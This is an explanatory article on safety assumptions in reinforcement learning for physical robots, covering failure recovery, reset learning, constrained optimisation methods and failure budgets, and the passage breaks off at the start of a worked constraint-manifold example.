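# Safety assumptions in reinforcement learning on physical robots

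## How robots learn by trial and error, and where safety assumptions enter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself so that high scores become more frequent. In robotics, the program is a controller that reads the robot's sensors and sends commands to the motors many times a second. Engineers use this method for tasks whose physics are hard to write down, such as walking on loose ground or picking up a cube located by a camera. The main drawback is that the robot has to make errors to learn, and an error on a physical machine can break a gearbox or injure someone nearby. Every way of training robots by trial and error therefore depends on assumptions about what happens when a trial goes wrong.

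### The learning loop

In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) trained a Unitree A1, a commercial four-legged robot with three motors in each leg, to walk. Twenty times a second, the controller received the robot's *state*, the numbers that describe its situation: the tilt and turning rate of the trunk, an estimate of its speed, the angle and speed of every joint, which feet touched the ground, and the previous command. The controller returned an *action*, here a target angle for each of the 12 joints. The *policy*, or learned controller, is the rule that maps states to actions, in this case a neural network.

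After each action, a formula computed the robot's *reward*. The robot received one point per step while it moved forward at between one and two times a target speed and fewer points at other speeds, and it lost a small amount for spinning. The goal of learning is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

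Training is divided into *episodes*, each an attempt that begins in a starting state and ends in success, failure or a time limit. Smith and colleagues ended an episode when the robot's trunk rolled or pitched by more than 30 degrees. A *reset* then has to return the robot to a starting state. They used a separate policy, taken from earlier work, to do this.

Improvement also requires *exploration*, which means trying actions whose results are still unknown. For the first minute the program picked every action at random. After that it updated the policy in the 0.05 seconds between actions. A second network, the *critic*, estimated how much reward would follow from a given action in a given state. At each step the program corrected the critic 20 times, then shifted the policy once towards actions with high estimated reward. At first the robot mostly shuffled backwards. After five minutes it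 inched forward, after ten it took large steps but could not keep its balance, and after 15 it walked more conservatively and stayed up. All four runs on flat ground succeeded within about 20 minutes on the physical robot, and the same method worked on a mattress, bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail.

Some details matter for safety. In early trials the reward measured forward speed in the robot's own frame of reference, and the robot learned to dive forward, because a body pitching onto its head moves fast in the direction it faces. The researchers fixed this by measuring speed along the ground. The reward also had no penalty for falling, so a robot that fell lost only the reward it would have gone on to collect. The indoor floor had foam tiles on it.

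### Three training routes

The consequences of an error depend on where training happens. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, an October 2026 tutorial by Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, describes training in simulation followed by deployment as the common approach in robotics. It also describes work that learns directly on hardware and work that continues to adapt the policy during use.

Learning from scratch on the physical robot is the riskiest approach. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes what was, to its authors' knowledge, the first four-legged robot to learn to walk this way using neural networks and no simulation. The robot learned in two hours. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025) trained a heavier, 60-kilogram physical quadruped from scratch within an hour and without a fall. Their reward put less weight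 on speed and more on staying level as the trunk neared a tilt limit.

Two-legged robots are harder to train. In *STRIDE*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) got two humanoid models to walk after about 13 minutes of collected experience, but only in simulation and with roughly 440 falls per run, or about one every two seconds of motion. In the runs that succeeded, 99% of the falls came before the robot could walk. Each fall on a real humanoid wears the hardware and requires a reset. If each reset took a minute, resets would add about seven hours to the 13 minutes of learning.

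The second route is to train in simulation, so that these falls happen in software. A simulator can run thousands of copies of a robot at once, faster than real time. According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), a stable two-legged gait typically takes tens of millions of interactions, which on hardware would mean months of continuous operation under human supervision. That figure looks high for plain forward walking, since Bohlinger and Peters needed only 13 minutes, or about 39,000 interactions at 50 commands a second. Their result does much less to weaken the case for simulation as a way to avoid real falls. Training in simulation endangers neither hardware nor people, and the risk comes all at once when the finished policy first runs on a machine that differs from its model. The usual preparation is domain randomisation, which varies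 friction, mass and delays during simulated training.

On the third route, a policy first learns in simulation or from human demonstrations, and then gets further training on the real robot, called *fine-tuning*. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) takes this route because it considers learning from scratch on hardware "likely to be highly unsafe and time-consuming". Its more than 100 training runs on a robot arm, a quadruped and a fast model race car showed that a good starting policy can get worse. The critic learned its estimates in the simulator, and some of them are too high for the real robot. The policy shifts towards the overrated actions, which take the robot into states that the critic has seen even less of, where its estimates are worse still.

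Their analysis shows that the error in one policy update is at most β·C·q^M·e, where e is the critic's current error, q (below 1) is the share of that error that survives one correction, M is the number of corrections before the policy moves, β is the size of the policy's step, and C measures how strongly the policy reacts to the critic. Correcting the critic more often before each policy update and taking smaller policy steps both shrink this bound. Combined with keeping the old simulation data in the training mix, these changes gave stable improvement on all three robots.

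Fine-tuning thus starts from a robot that can already do something, but it still exposes the hardware. Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *SLowRL*, fine-tuned a deliberately fragile trotting policy and counted an average of 14.25 falls or crashes per run with no protection, and 7.5 with a recovery policy that took over near dangerous tilts. They got to zero only by also restricting how far training could alter the policy. (Their work covers simulation and a physical Unitree Go2; the table of falls does not separate the two.)

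People take part in training mostly by resetting the robot. In As and colleagues' experiments, someone reset the robot by hand after every episode, which for the race car lasted 250 steps at 60 steps a second, or about four seconds. Smith and colleagues had someone lift the A1 and turn it round when it strayed from the training area. Both routes that train on hardware put a person within reach of a machine whose next action may be partly random.

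### Assumptions, requirements and guarantees

A *safety assumption* is a condition, stated or not, that a method's safety claim relies on. It differs from a requirement, which is what the robot must achieve, and from a guarantee, which is what follows if the assumptions hold. For a hospital delivery robot, "The robot must not fall in a corridor" is a requirement. "The floor is never more slippery than dry linoleum" is an assumption, and whether it holds depends on how the floor is cleaned, not on the robot's programming. "On such a floor the robot falls at most once in 10,000 trips" is a guarantee.

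Most safety claims about learned controllers fit one general form:

**If A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ all hold, then Pr(failure) ≤ δ.**

Failure here means entering a state in the *failure set*, such as a fall or a collision, and δ is a small number. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, sorts methods by how strong a claim of this kind they support. At the top level, the robot satisfies every constraint at every step, so δ is zero. One level down, each constraint holds with at least a chosen probability p, so δ is 1 − p. At the lowest level, the method limits the expected amount of violation or only encourages safe behaviour, for instance by subtracting points for violations.

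The form has two traps. One is the period that δ covers. A robot that receives 20 commands a second takes 72,000 steps in an hour, and a one-in-a-million chance of failure at each step can add up to about 7% over that hour. The other trap is the "if". When an assumption is false the bound no longer applies, and the true risk could be anything. Someone unsure of the assumptions can only claim that

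**Pr(failure) ≤ δ + Pr(at least one assumption is false).**

Suppose a proof gives δ = 0.1%, and there is a 5% chance that the floor is slicker than the proof assumes. The bound is then 5.1%. Cutting δ to 0.01% would lower the bound only to about 5.0%, but measuring the floor for an afternoon might lower it much more.

The walking experiments rest on both stated and unstated assumptions. As and colleagues state that their bound on the policy's error requires each correction to shrink the critic's error and treats the networks as approximately linear near their current settings. The trials on the A1 relied on unstated assumptions that a sensor would register tilt in time, that the reset policy would work from wherever the robot landed, and that the robot was small enough to survive its falls. The last assumption would fail for a heavier robot on concrete.

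Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong prove their method partially stable under certain conditions, including that the dynamics are gentle and that the best solution incurs no penalty. They point out that a simulated one-legged hopper violates both of these conditions. On hardware, they observed an hour without falls. This is a good result, but it would be a guarantee only with an argument that the next hour, or the next robot, meets the same conditions.

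Brunke and colleagues hold that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the problem statement. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems for robots, sets out more practical requirements for a safety claim. The hazards must be clearly defined, it must be settled who or what may intervene, and the evidence must cover the relevant conditions of learning and operation.

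### What the engineer has to know beforehand

The strength of a guarantee depends heavily on how much the engineer knows before the robot moves. Brunke and colleagues describe how two research traditions approach this. Control theory, the older one, starts from a mathematical model of the robot. Robust control, for example, assumes a known limit on all disturbances and finds one controller that stays stable for every disturbance within that limit. Because this controller is designed for the worst case, it is cautious and usually performs poorly in ordinary conditions. Reinforcement learning generally starts without a model and learns from data, so it can handle tasks that nobody can model well, but this leaves little basis for proving a guarantee.

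Five years later the tutorial by Schoellig and colleagues compares the methods side by side. Some of its entries, in shortened form:

| Method | Knowledge needed beforehand | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression of the robot's dynamics | Linear structure, or a fixed set of functions to combine | Stability and constraint satisfaction, robust or with a stated probability |
| Bayesian linear regression, which also estimates its own uncertainty | The functions to combine, a prior distribution and a model of the noise | Constraints hold with a stated probability or within worst-case bounds; overconfident if the functions are wrong |
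| Model-based reinforcement learning, which learns a model of the dynamics | Reward, states and actions; structure in the model is optional | Safety through additions such as safety filters or soft constraints |
| Model-free reinforcement learning | Reward, states and actions; nothing about the dynamics | "None intrinsic" |

The last row covers the method that taught the A1 to walk. "None intrinsic" means that the learning procedure supplies no bound δ, so any guarantee about the robot has to come from something engineers add, such as a joint limit, a second controller, or a fence. Each addition brings its own assumptions. Policies learned this way are not necessarily dangerous, and plenty of them work well. The Bayesian row shows that even a method with a proper proof can still be wrong with high confidence if the engineer picked the wrong functions at the start.

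### Safe while learning, safe in use

Researchers also have to state whether a safety guarantee applies during training, after deployment, or both, because a method can provide one without the other. During training, the policy keeps changing and exploring. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that while the robot's dynamics are uncertain, the effects of any action are too, so every interaction is to some degree an experiment and may end in catastrophe. After deployment, the policy has usually stopped changing, but it runs for much longer and in places that training may not have covered.

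*SafeExplorer* (2026) addresses safety only during training. A recovery controller intervenes to prevent falls, and the learning rule accounts for the steps on which it intervened. According to the paper, the method alters "only the training-time safety profile" and does not change what the deployed policy can do. The experiments use a simulated quadruped, so the method has so far prevented falls only in simulation.

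*Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) uses a safety filter, which checks each action the finished policy proposes and changes the dangerous ones. A filter used this way can't prevent falls while the policy is still learning. If the training took place on hardware, those falls may already have damaged the robot.

Using a safety filter only in training or only in service can leave a gap between the two phases. A policy trained with a filter but deployed without one may have had little practice in the states where the filter used to intervene, and a policy trained without a filter is overridden for the first time in service. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) keeps the same filter in both phases, so the policy is corrected while it learns and comes to choose actions that seldom trigger the filter. Fine-tuning in service removes the boundary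 between the phases, since the robot is then exploring among the people it works for.

In either phase, the assumptions behind a safety claim fall into four groups. Assumptions about tolerable failure cover which failures count and how many are acceptable. For example, a researcher who lays foam and lets a small robot fall is treating those falls as acceptable. Assumptions about takeover cover what acts when the learned controller errs, and whether it can act in time from the robot's current state. Assumptions about training data cover how the robot's experience was gathered, and whether the simulator, demonstrations or supervised trials resemble the work it will do. Assumptions about testing cover where people tested the controller, and how far a good result there carries over to other conditions, such as a different floor or a heavier load.

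## Recoverable and irreversible failures

Whether a failure is tolerable depends largely on who can undo it. Undoing a failure means returning the robot and its surroundings to a state in which the task can start again and nothing of value is missing. A robot can undo a *recoverable failure* by itself, for example by getting up after a stumble. An *intervention-requiring failure*, a term from the training method FARL, needs a person to undo it, and nobody can undo an *irreversible failure*.

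### Five failures that test the division

Whether a failure is recoverable depends on the robot's abilities as much as on the event. A robot can recover from a fall onto a mat only if it can stand up from the position it lands in. If it has no stand-up controller, or a leg is trapped under its body, someone has to lift it.

When a robot spills water, a person normally has to wipe the table and refill the cup, which takes about a minute. But if the puddle is left long enough for someone to slip on it, wiping it up will not undo the injury. Whether a broken glass counts as irreversible depends on whose glass it was. A laboratory with a box of spares can carry on at once, so for the experiment the breakage only requires intervention, but for the owner of an heirloom the loss is irreversible.

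Gearbox wear is hard to classify because it happens gradually. Every hard landing and jerky command removes a little metal, and resetting the robot doesn't restore it. A mechanic can eventually replace the gearbox, so the wear is a failure that requires intervention, but it develops over months. Counts of falls don't include this wear, and it leaves the robot slightly different at the start of each episode.

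A robot that falls onto a bystander might get up undamaged, with the same joint angles and tilt as before. Its sensors would show that it had recovered, even if the bystander had a permanent injury. A definition of failure that covers only the robot's state would therefore classify this fall as recoverable, like a fall onto a mat.

### The assumption that every state can be reached again

Many learning methods assume that no failure is irreversible. The technical name for this assumption is *ergodicity*: from any state, some policy can take the robot to any other state. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, put it informally as "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". More exactly, for every pair of states s and s′ there is a policy π such that

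**Pr(the robot eventually reaches s′, starting from s and following π) = 1.**

Exploration methods that favour whatever the robot has tried least assume that it can always get back to an earlier state, so a bad choice only wastes time. Moldovan and Abbeel objected that most physical systems would break before they had explored much. One of their examples was a helicopter learning to fly, which cannot recover on its own after a crash.

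They proposed a weaker condition in its place. Suppose an operator may recall the robot at any moment. An exploration policy is safe at level p if there is a single return policy for which

**Pr(the robot gets home from wherever it was at the recall) ≥ p.**

The return policy has to be a single policy because the robot may not know which world it is in. For example, the way back from a room might be through either an upper or a lower corridor, with equal odds. A way back exists in both cases, but a robot that can't tell which corridor leads back can't count on getting home.

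Checking whether any policy meets this condition is NP-hard, so the computing time can grow very quickly with the size of the problem. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore used a cautious estimate. Their program first finds the best return policy and, for every state, a lower bound on the chance of getting home. It then picks the exploration policy expected to yield the most new information, provided that the average of these bounds, minus a penalty for uncertainty about each move, stays at or above p.

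They tested this in simulation, using height data from a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars. The simulated rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily drive into places it could not leave. Without the safety condition, it soon got stuck in a crater, having reduced the uncertainty of its map by 3,214 units. With the condition, the reduction was 7,680 units at p = 0.98 and 35,975 at p = 0.70. The rover thus learned more with the safety condition than without it, though planning each move took about 5.9 seconds instead of 1.6. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) kept the guaranteed return and reduced the computation. However, both methods need a finite list of states, and a legged robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously.

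In most robot training, resets between episodes hide irreversible failures. When a walking robot falls and can't get up, someone lifts it back onto its feet and the next episode begins. In the recorded data, every fall leads back to the starting position with no reward penalty, so the environment looks ergodic. In service, there may be no way back from a fall. A delivery robot that falls on 2% of its trips has a 98% success rate in training, but in a building with nobody to lift it, it would complete 49 trips on average before a fall stopped it permanently.

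### Leave no Trace: learning to reset

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, proposed that the robot should learn to do its own resets. Their method trains two policies together and works as follows:

1. The *forward policy* attempts the task. The *reset policy* has the same sensors and motors but earns its reward for getting back to a starting state, such as standing upright.
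2. Before the robot carries out an action a that the forward policy proposes in state s, the reset policy's critic estimates its value, Q_reset(s, a). If a successful reset earns 1 and anything else earns 0, this value is the estimated probability that the robot can still get back after taking the action.
3. If Q_reset(s, a) is below a threshold Q_min, the robot does not take the action, and the reset policy takes over at once. This is an *early abort*.
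4. If no abort occurs, the forward policy runs until the episode's time is up, and then the reset policy takes over.
5. If the reset policy fails N times in a row, the program asks a person for a *hard reset*.

With Q_min at 0.4, for instance, the robot may take a step that leaves a 70% chance of getting back, but not one that leaves 30%. As the reset policy improves, more states pass this test and the robot can explore further. The critic is unreliable in unfamiliar states, so Eysenbach and colleagues usually trained 20 critics from different initial weights and aborted if any of them gave a value below the threshold. With a single critic, a simulated arm failed to learn to push a puck to a target.

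The experiments in *Leave no Trace* all took place in simulation. On the puck task, the method reached the same final reward as ordinary training with half as many hard resets. For a running robot on a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many hard resets as ordinary training and earned a higher reward, because the robot wasted less time at the bottom of the cliff. In a small grid world, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without lengthening training.

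Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until the robot has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. That may be acceptable when the failure leaves a puck on the floor, but when the failure is irreversible, the first visit has already done the damage. The method also counts all manual resets as equally bad, although, as they point out, breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

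### Learning to walk with few manual resets

In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) pursued the same aim on hardware, using a Minitaur, a four-legged robot weighing about 7 kilograms. They dealt separately with each reason a person might have to step in.

The researchers kept the robot inside its 5-by-2-metre training area by having it learn to walk forwards and backwards in the same session. Before each episode, the program chose whichever direction led towards the centre. A limit on the trunk's tilt, built into the learning objective, discouraged falls. When the robot fell anyway, a hand-written stand-up controller pushed it upright. The researchers fixed a cardboard box under the body to give the legs room to move after a fall. They also hung the cables overhead and smoothed the motor commands to reduce wear.

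In one session on flat ground, the robot fell 16 times and flipped over 33 times, and the stand-up controller got it back up all 49 times. Without the choice of direction, the robot would have left the training area 40 times. Ha and colleagues had to step in only twice across three such sessions, both times in the same session, because the robot was stuck in a corner. An earlier system for the same kind of robot needed more than a hundred manual resets. The new system still needed 20 to 30 manual resets on a soft mattress and on doormats with crevices, partly because the training areas were smaller and partly because a foot sometimes jammed in a crevice.

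The robot needed no interventions in these results, but it still failed 49 times. The failures were recoverable because the robot was light, the box kept its legs free and the floor was flat. The doormat changed only the floor, and some of the falls then required intervention.

Later work replaced parts of both systems. Smith and colleagues' A1 used a learned reset policy to get up instead of a hand-written one. Daneshmand and colleagues' recovery policy intervenes before a fall, much as an early abort does. However, As and colleagues' 2026 experiments still relied on a person for manual resets.

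### What a robot learns when the episode ends at the first failure

Many training programs stop an episode as soon as the robot falls. As with the A1, the lost future reward then discourages falling even without a penalty. Suppose a robot earns one point per step and the discount factor γ is 0.99. A robot that falls after L steps collects (1 − γ^L)/(1 − γ) points, which is 9.6 points for a fall after 10 steps and approaches 100 for a robot that never falls. But if the reward is negative on most steps, as it is when it consists mainly of penalties for energy use, the robot does best by falling early, because that ends the penalties.

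When training episodes end at a failure, the policy learns nothing about what to do afterward. As a physical robot topples, its motors may still have power, and the network keeps turning sensor readings into commands that no training example has shaped. Ending the episode also makes all failures equal, because a robot that sinks to its knees and one that lands on its head both lose the rest of their reward.

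Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) found in *Arrive and Survive* that contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains a robot to reach goals without a hand-written reward, can fail to teach the robot that falling is bad. The program takes a recorded state and action, picks a state that the robot reached later in the same episode, and treats it as a goal that the action helped to reach. If the robot fell, only the states before the fall are available, and the usual method scales them up to full weight. An action followed by ten steps and a fall therefore counts as much as one followed by hundreds of steady steps.

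The missing quantity is what Li and colleagues call the *survival mass*, the share of the discounted future that comes before any failure. For a recorded episode with L steps left before the failure it is

**Z = 1 − γ^L.**

With γ = 0.99, Z is 0.10 for ten remaining steps and 0.99 for 500. The correction trains a small network to estimate Z from whether the episode ended in failure, then adds log Z to each action's score. A second correction gives short, failed episodes less weight when training the critic, but it made little difference on its own.

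The corrected method kept the robot alive longer on average in all 12 simulated tasks. A humanoid spent 266 of 1,000 steps at its goal, up from 22 under the old method. The lower figure fits what Li and colleagues call catastrophic failure bootstrapping, in which short episodes that end in a fall fill the early training data, and learning from them keeps the policy stuck in behaviour that leads to more falls. The simulated Ant, a four-legged robot, had a different problem under the old method. On some tasks, it often reached the goal but failed to stay there safely. With the corrected method, the share of episodes in which the robot reached its goal at all rose on seven tasks and fell on five. The humanoid still usually fell well before the time limit; in a comparison with smaller networks, it lasted 413 steps on average, up from 114. One bit per episode can thus teach a robot to delay failure,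 but it does not show how bad a failure was. Li and colleagues also note that their method does not directly address harms that leave the episode running, such as gradual wear.

### Learning to fail with less damage

One response is to train the robot on the part of the fall that other methods cut off. Strauch, Müller and colleagues (2025) at Disney Research did this in *Robot Crash Course*. Each of their simulated episodes starts with a two-legged robot tilted by up to 30 degrees and moving at up to 2 metres per second, and continues until the robot lies still on the ground. Smith and colleagues ended their episodes when the tilt reached 30 degrees.

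The reward subtracts points for contact forces, weighted by body part. The researchers knew from earlier accidents that the head was damaged most, followed by the shoulders and elbows, so they gave the head a weight of 4, the shoulders 3, the elbows 2, and the pelvis and legs 1. Another part of the reward encourages the robot to end in a pose chosen by the user, such as one from which it can easily stand up. This part starts at zero and grows during the fall, so that reducing the impact takes priority at first.

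In simulation, the learned falls produced much lower forces than the usual responses of switching the motors off, softening the joints or freezing them. In another test, the researchers treated a battery on the robot's back as the most delicate part, and the 95th-percentile force on it dropped from 3,322 newtons to 811. The hardware evidence is thinner. Strauch and colleagues pushed one 16.2-kilogram robot over with a stick, using ten different end poses, and saw no noticeable damage, but they did not report impact forces. They also started the falls deliberately, whereas a robot in service would need a separate mechanism to predict a fall and switch to the falling policy in time.

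This reward protects only the robot. A person is softer than concrete, so a policy that minimised the forces on the robot's head could, in principle, earn a high reward by making the robot fall on someone.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, put the person's space first. They define a harm function h(s), which is positive when any part of the robot is inside a protected region and grows with the depth of the intrusion. The best achievable outcome from a state s is

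**V(s) = the lowest peak value of h that any policy can achieve from s.**

If V(s) is zero or less, the robot can stay safe and should earn as much reward as it can while doing so. If V(s) is positive, some harm is unavoidable, and the robot should keep the peak harm as low as possible.

One of their test problems illustrates the difference with a cart that must stay between −1 and 1 on a line and can brake at a rate of at most 1. At position 0.9, moving outwards at speed 0.4, the cart needs a distance of 0.4²/2 = 0.08 to stop, so it can stay inside. At speed 1 it needs 0.5, so even if it brakes fully at once it will reach 1.4, for a peak harm of 0.4. Any delay in braking increases that harm.

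FAITH does this with a learned safety filter. A critic predicts the peak harm that would follow from an action, and a second network changes the task policy's action by minimising

**(size of the change)² + λ × (predicted harm above the permitted level).**

When a safe action exists, a large λ pushes the network towards the nearest one. When none exists, the harm term stays positive for every action, so the same formula favours the least harmful action without a separate emergency controller. On the cart problem, the average peak harm from starting states with no safe action was 0.1499, the same as the calculated optimum.

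Zhang and colleagues tested their filter on a simulated 29-joint Unitree G1 humanoid that was pushed near a protected region. The robot stayed out of the region in 85.5% of trials, slightly above the 84.5% for the best competing filter and well above the 21.5% for a walking policy with no filter. In trials where every method failed, the average peak intrusion was about 40% lower with their filter than without one. Under hard pushes, the robot fell away from the region instead of keeping its balance, which reduced its walking reward. Zhang and colleagues do not count a fall as unsafe in these figures.

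The controller also ran on a physical G1, with boxes standing in for a person. After a light push the robot kept its balance, and after a stronger one it fell away from the boxes. These demonstrations did not include failure statistics, and the evaluation did not measure impact severity or injury. Neither work shows that a robot can fall safely in a crowd, where there may be no free floor to fall on.

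### "The training failures were harmless"

Harmless failures during training can seem to justify putting a robot into service. Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. The robot failed many times in training and caused no harm.
2. In service it will fail in the same ways, and no more often.
3. A given failure costs as much in service as it did in training.

A trained robot usually falls much less than a learning one, and the falls seen during training are often harmless. However, a record of harmless falls is weaker evidence that the remaining failures are acceptable than it may seem. If none of 49 independent falls caused harm, the true share of harmful falls could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Wear can also build up unnoticed through all 49.

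The third premise is the weak one. Expected harm is the number of failures multiplied by their average cost, and the cost depends on the surroundings:

| Failure | At the training site | In service |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | The robot lands on foam and stands up | It lands on a stair, or on a person |
| Spilled water | A researcher wipes the table | A visitor slips before anyone notices |
| Broken glass | A spare is in the cupboard | A child steps on a splinter |
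| Gearbox wear | A mechanic inspects the robot between runs | A joint gives way while the robot carries a load |

Fewer failures do not necessarily make up for this. A robot might fall 400 times on foam in training without harm, then fall only once in 1,000 trips after deployment. At 50 trips a day, it would still fall about 18 times a year. If somebody is within reach in one fall out of ten, nearly two falls a year could injure a person, compared with none in training. The one-in-ten figure may be too low, because people cause some of the falls by bumping into the robot and are therefore next to it when it falls.

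Counts of falls or manual resets cannot show this change because they weight every failure equally, wherever it happens. The one-bit signal in *Arrive and Survive* and the hard resets in *Leave no Trace* have the same limitation.

The argument can still work where the third premise holds. If a robot arm trains and works in the same fenced cell, with the same objects and the same technician nearby, its failures have much the same consequences in both phases. Elsewhere, the engineer has to reassess each failure at every new site, asking who could undo it there and how quickly. If a fall on the stairs turns out to be irreversible, the engineer can keep the robot off the stairs, make it lighter or slower, or show that it almost never falls there, which takes evidence other than more harmless falls on foam.

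## Failure budgets and limits at every step

An engineer who accepts some failures has to decide how many. The usual way to build that decision into training is a *constrained Markov decision process*, which counts failures separately from the reward. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

**E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d.**

Here r is the reward at each step and γ the discount factor, as before. The *cost* c measures failure, for example 1 on a step where the robot falls and 0 on every other step. E is the average over everything random, such as starting positions, exploration and patches of slippery floor. The *cost limit* d is the maximum expected cost allowed for the policy. The engineer chooses both c and d, and the formulation includes no test of whether either choice is sound.

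If the limit is 0.05 falls per episode, with every fall counted in full, a robot that runs 200 episodes a day and falls 10 times a day on average stays within the limit.

The average also doesn't show how severe the failures are. A robot that incurs a cost of 1 in 5% of episodes has an expected cost of 0.05 per episode, and so does one that incurs a cost of 50 in 0.1% of episodes. At 200 episodes a day, the first has ten small mishaps a day and the second has a serious accident about every five days, yet the formula rates them as equally safe. Testing can easily miss the difference, because the second robot has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 episodes without a serious accident.

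Discounting weakens the limit further. With γ = 0.99, a fall at step 300 adds only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, to the discounted cost. A robot that falls in every episode, but never before step 300, therefore satisfies a limit of 0.05. At 20 commands a second, step 300 comes after 15 seconds of walking. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) give the cost its own discount factor, which an engineer can set closer to 1 without changing the reward.

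### Lagrangian methods raise the price of failure

A simpler idea is to subtract a fixed penalty for each failure, but the right penalty is hard to guess. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried this on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but was supposed to stay inside a narrower safe region. The robot violated the safety limit heavily with a penalty weight of 1, and never learned to earn any reward with a weight of 5.

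A Lagrangian method adjusts the weight during training. It maximises reward − λ × (cost − d), and after each round of data collection it updates the weight by

**λ ← max(0, λ + α × (measured cost − d)),**

where α sets how fast λ moves. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls λ a "learned price of constraint violation". With d = 0.05 and α = 10, a robot that falls in 45% of its episodes sees the price rise by 4 per round. Once it falls in fewer than 5% of them, the price starts to drop.

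The penalty for failures rises only after the robot has failed too often. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting cycle, in which the penalty is too small and the robot breaks the limit, then the penalty overshoots and the robot becomes too cautious. Achiam and colleagues saw something similar with a simulated quadruped, which roughly kept to the limit until about the 350th training round, when it learned to run and its failures rose sharply before the penalty could catch up. Starting with a very high penalty kept some simpler simulated robots within the limit, but could greatly reduce their reward.

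Several newer methods try to shorten the delay. One family also responds to the current excess and how fast it is changing, as an industrial temperature controller does. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of outside disturbances and reports less oscillation, so far only in simulation. These corrections still rely on measured costs, so some failures have to happen first.

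### CPO restricts each update

*Constrained policy optimisation* (CPO), the method that Achiam and colleagues introduced, tries to predict the cost of a new policy before adopting it. Each update picks the policy with the highest estimated reward that meets two conditions:

1. The old policy's cost, plus the estimated change in cost from acting differently, is at most d.
2. The new policy's action probabilities differ from the old ones by at most δ on average.

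The second condition matters because the estimate uses states that the old policy visited. A policy that acts very differently would take the robot to other states, where the estimate may be badly wrong.

Achiam and colleagues prove a ceiling on the error:

**cost of the new policy ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²,**

where ε is the largest expected change in cost that the new policy's actions cause in any state. For δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the second term comes to 14. If each fall costs 1 and ends the episode, the cost can never exceed 1 anyway, so in this case the ceiling rules nothing out.

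In practice CPO often stays well below its ceiling. In Achiam and colleagues' simulated tasks, it held the cost close to the limit through most of training. However, the working version relies on finite samples and simplified formulas, so an update can produce a policy that breaks the limit. CPO then switches to updates that only reduce the cost, but the robot keeps failing too often until they take effect.

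Neither approach therefore ensures that the limit holds while the robot is learning. Achiam and colleagues claim "near-constraint satisfaction" at each update of constrained policy optimization (CPO). Wachi and colleagues are stricter. In their overview, neither CPO nor the common Lagrangian methods guarantee safety during or after training. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet guaranteed near-zero violations during learning.

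### Four different limits

"The robot stays within its safety limit" can mean several things. Wachi and colleagues compare seven formulations, and four of them show the main differences:

| What is limited | Condition | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[c₀ + γc₁ + …] ≤ d | A rare disaster, if most episodes are clean |
| Probability of any failure | Pr(failure at any step of the episode) ≤ p | Failure in a share p of episodes, however severe |
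| Expected cost at every step | E[c] ≤ ξ at each step | A small risk at each step, which adds up |
| Cost at every step, with probability one | Pr(c ≤ ξ) = 1 at each step | No violation, provided the assumptions hold |

How strict a per-step limit is depends on what the engineer limits. Limiting expected falls to 0.0001 per step still allows 0.05 expected falls over a 500-step episode, or the same ten falls a day. The limit does stop a policy from concentrating all that risk in one dangerous moment, such as a jump off a kerb.

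The first two limits are related because the chance of at least one failure is never greater than the expected number of failures. An undiscounted limit of 0.05 expected failures therefore also keeps the chance of any failure at or below 5%. But a 5% limit on the chance of any failure does not keep expected failures at or below 0.05. A robot arm that bumps a shelf in only 1% of episodes, but 20 times in each of those, has 0.2 expected bumps per episode. Wachi and colleagues note that training directly on the probability of any failure is difficult, so most researchers use an approximation, such as the limit on expected failures, or make further assumptions.

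A limit that must hold with probability one can also apply to a total over many steps. The program tracks how much of the budget is left and allows no step that would use more than that. An arm with a budget of three light touches per episode can then never make more than three in any episode. If the limit applied only to the average, the arm could make thirty touches in one episode and none in the next nine.

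According to Wachi and colleagues, limits that must hold with probability one usually give more safety and less reward. Algorithms that guarantee safety during training typically use limits at every step, but preventing a violation requires knowing beforehand which actions would cause it.

### Learning on the constraint manifold

Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, get this knowledge from the robot's geometry and equations of motion. Their method, ATACOM, changes what the policy's commands do, so that even a random command should keep the robot within its limits. Take a robot hand that must stay behind a table edge at x = 1 metre, with a controller that sets its speed directly:

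1. The engineer writes the limit as x − 1 ≤ 0.
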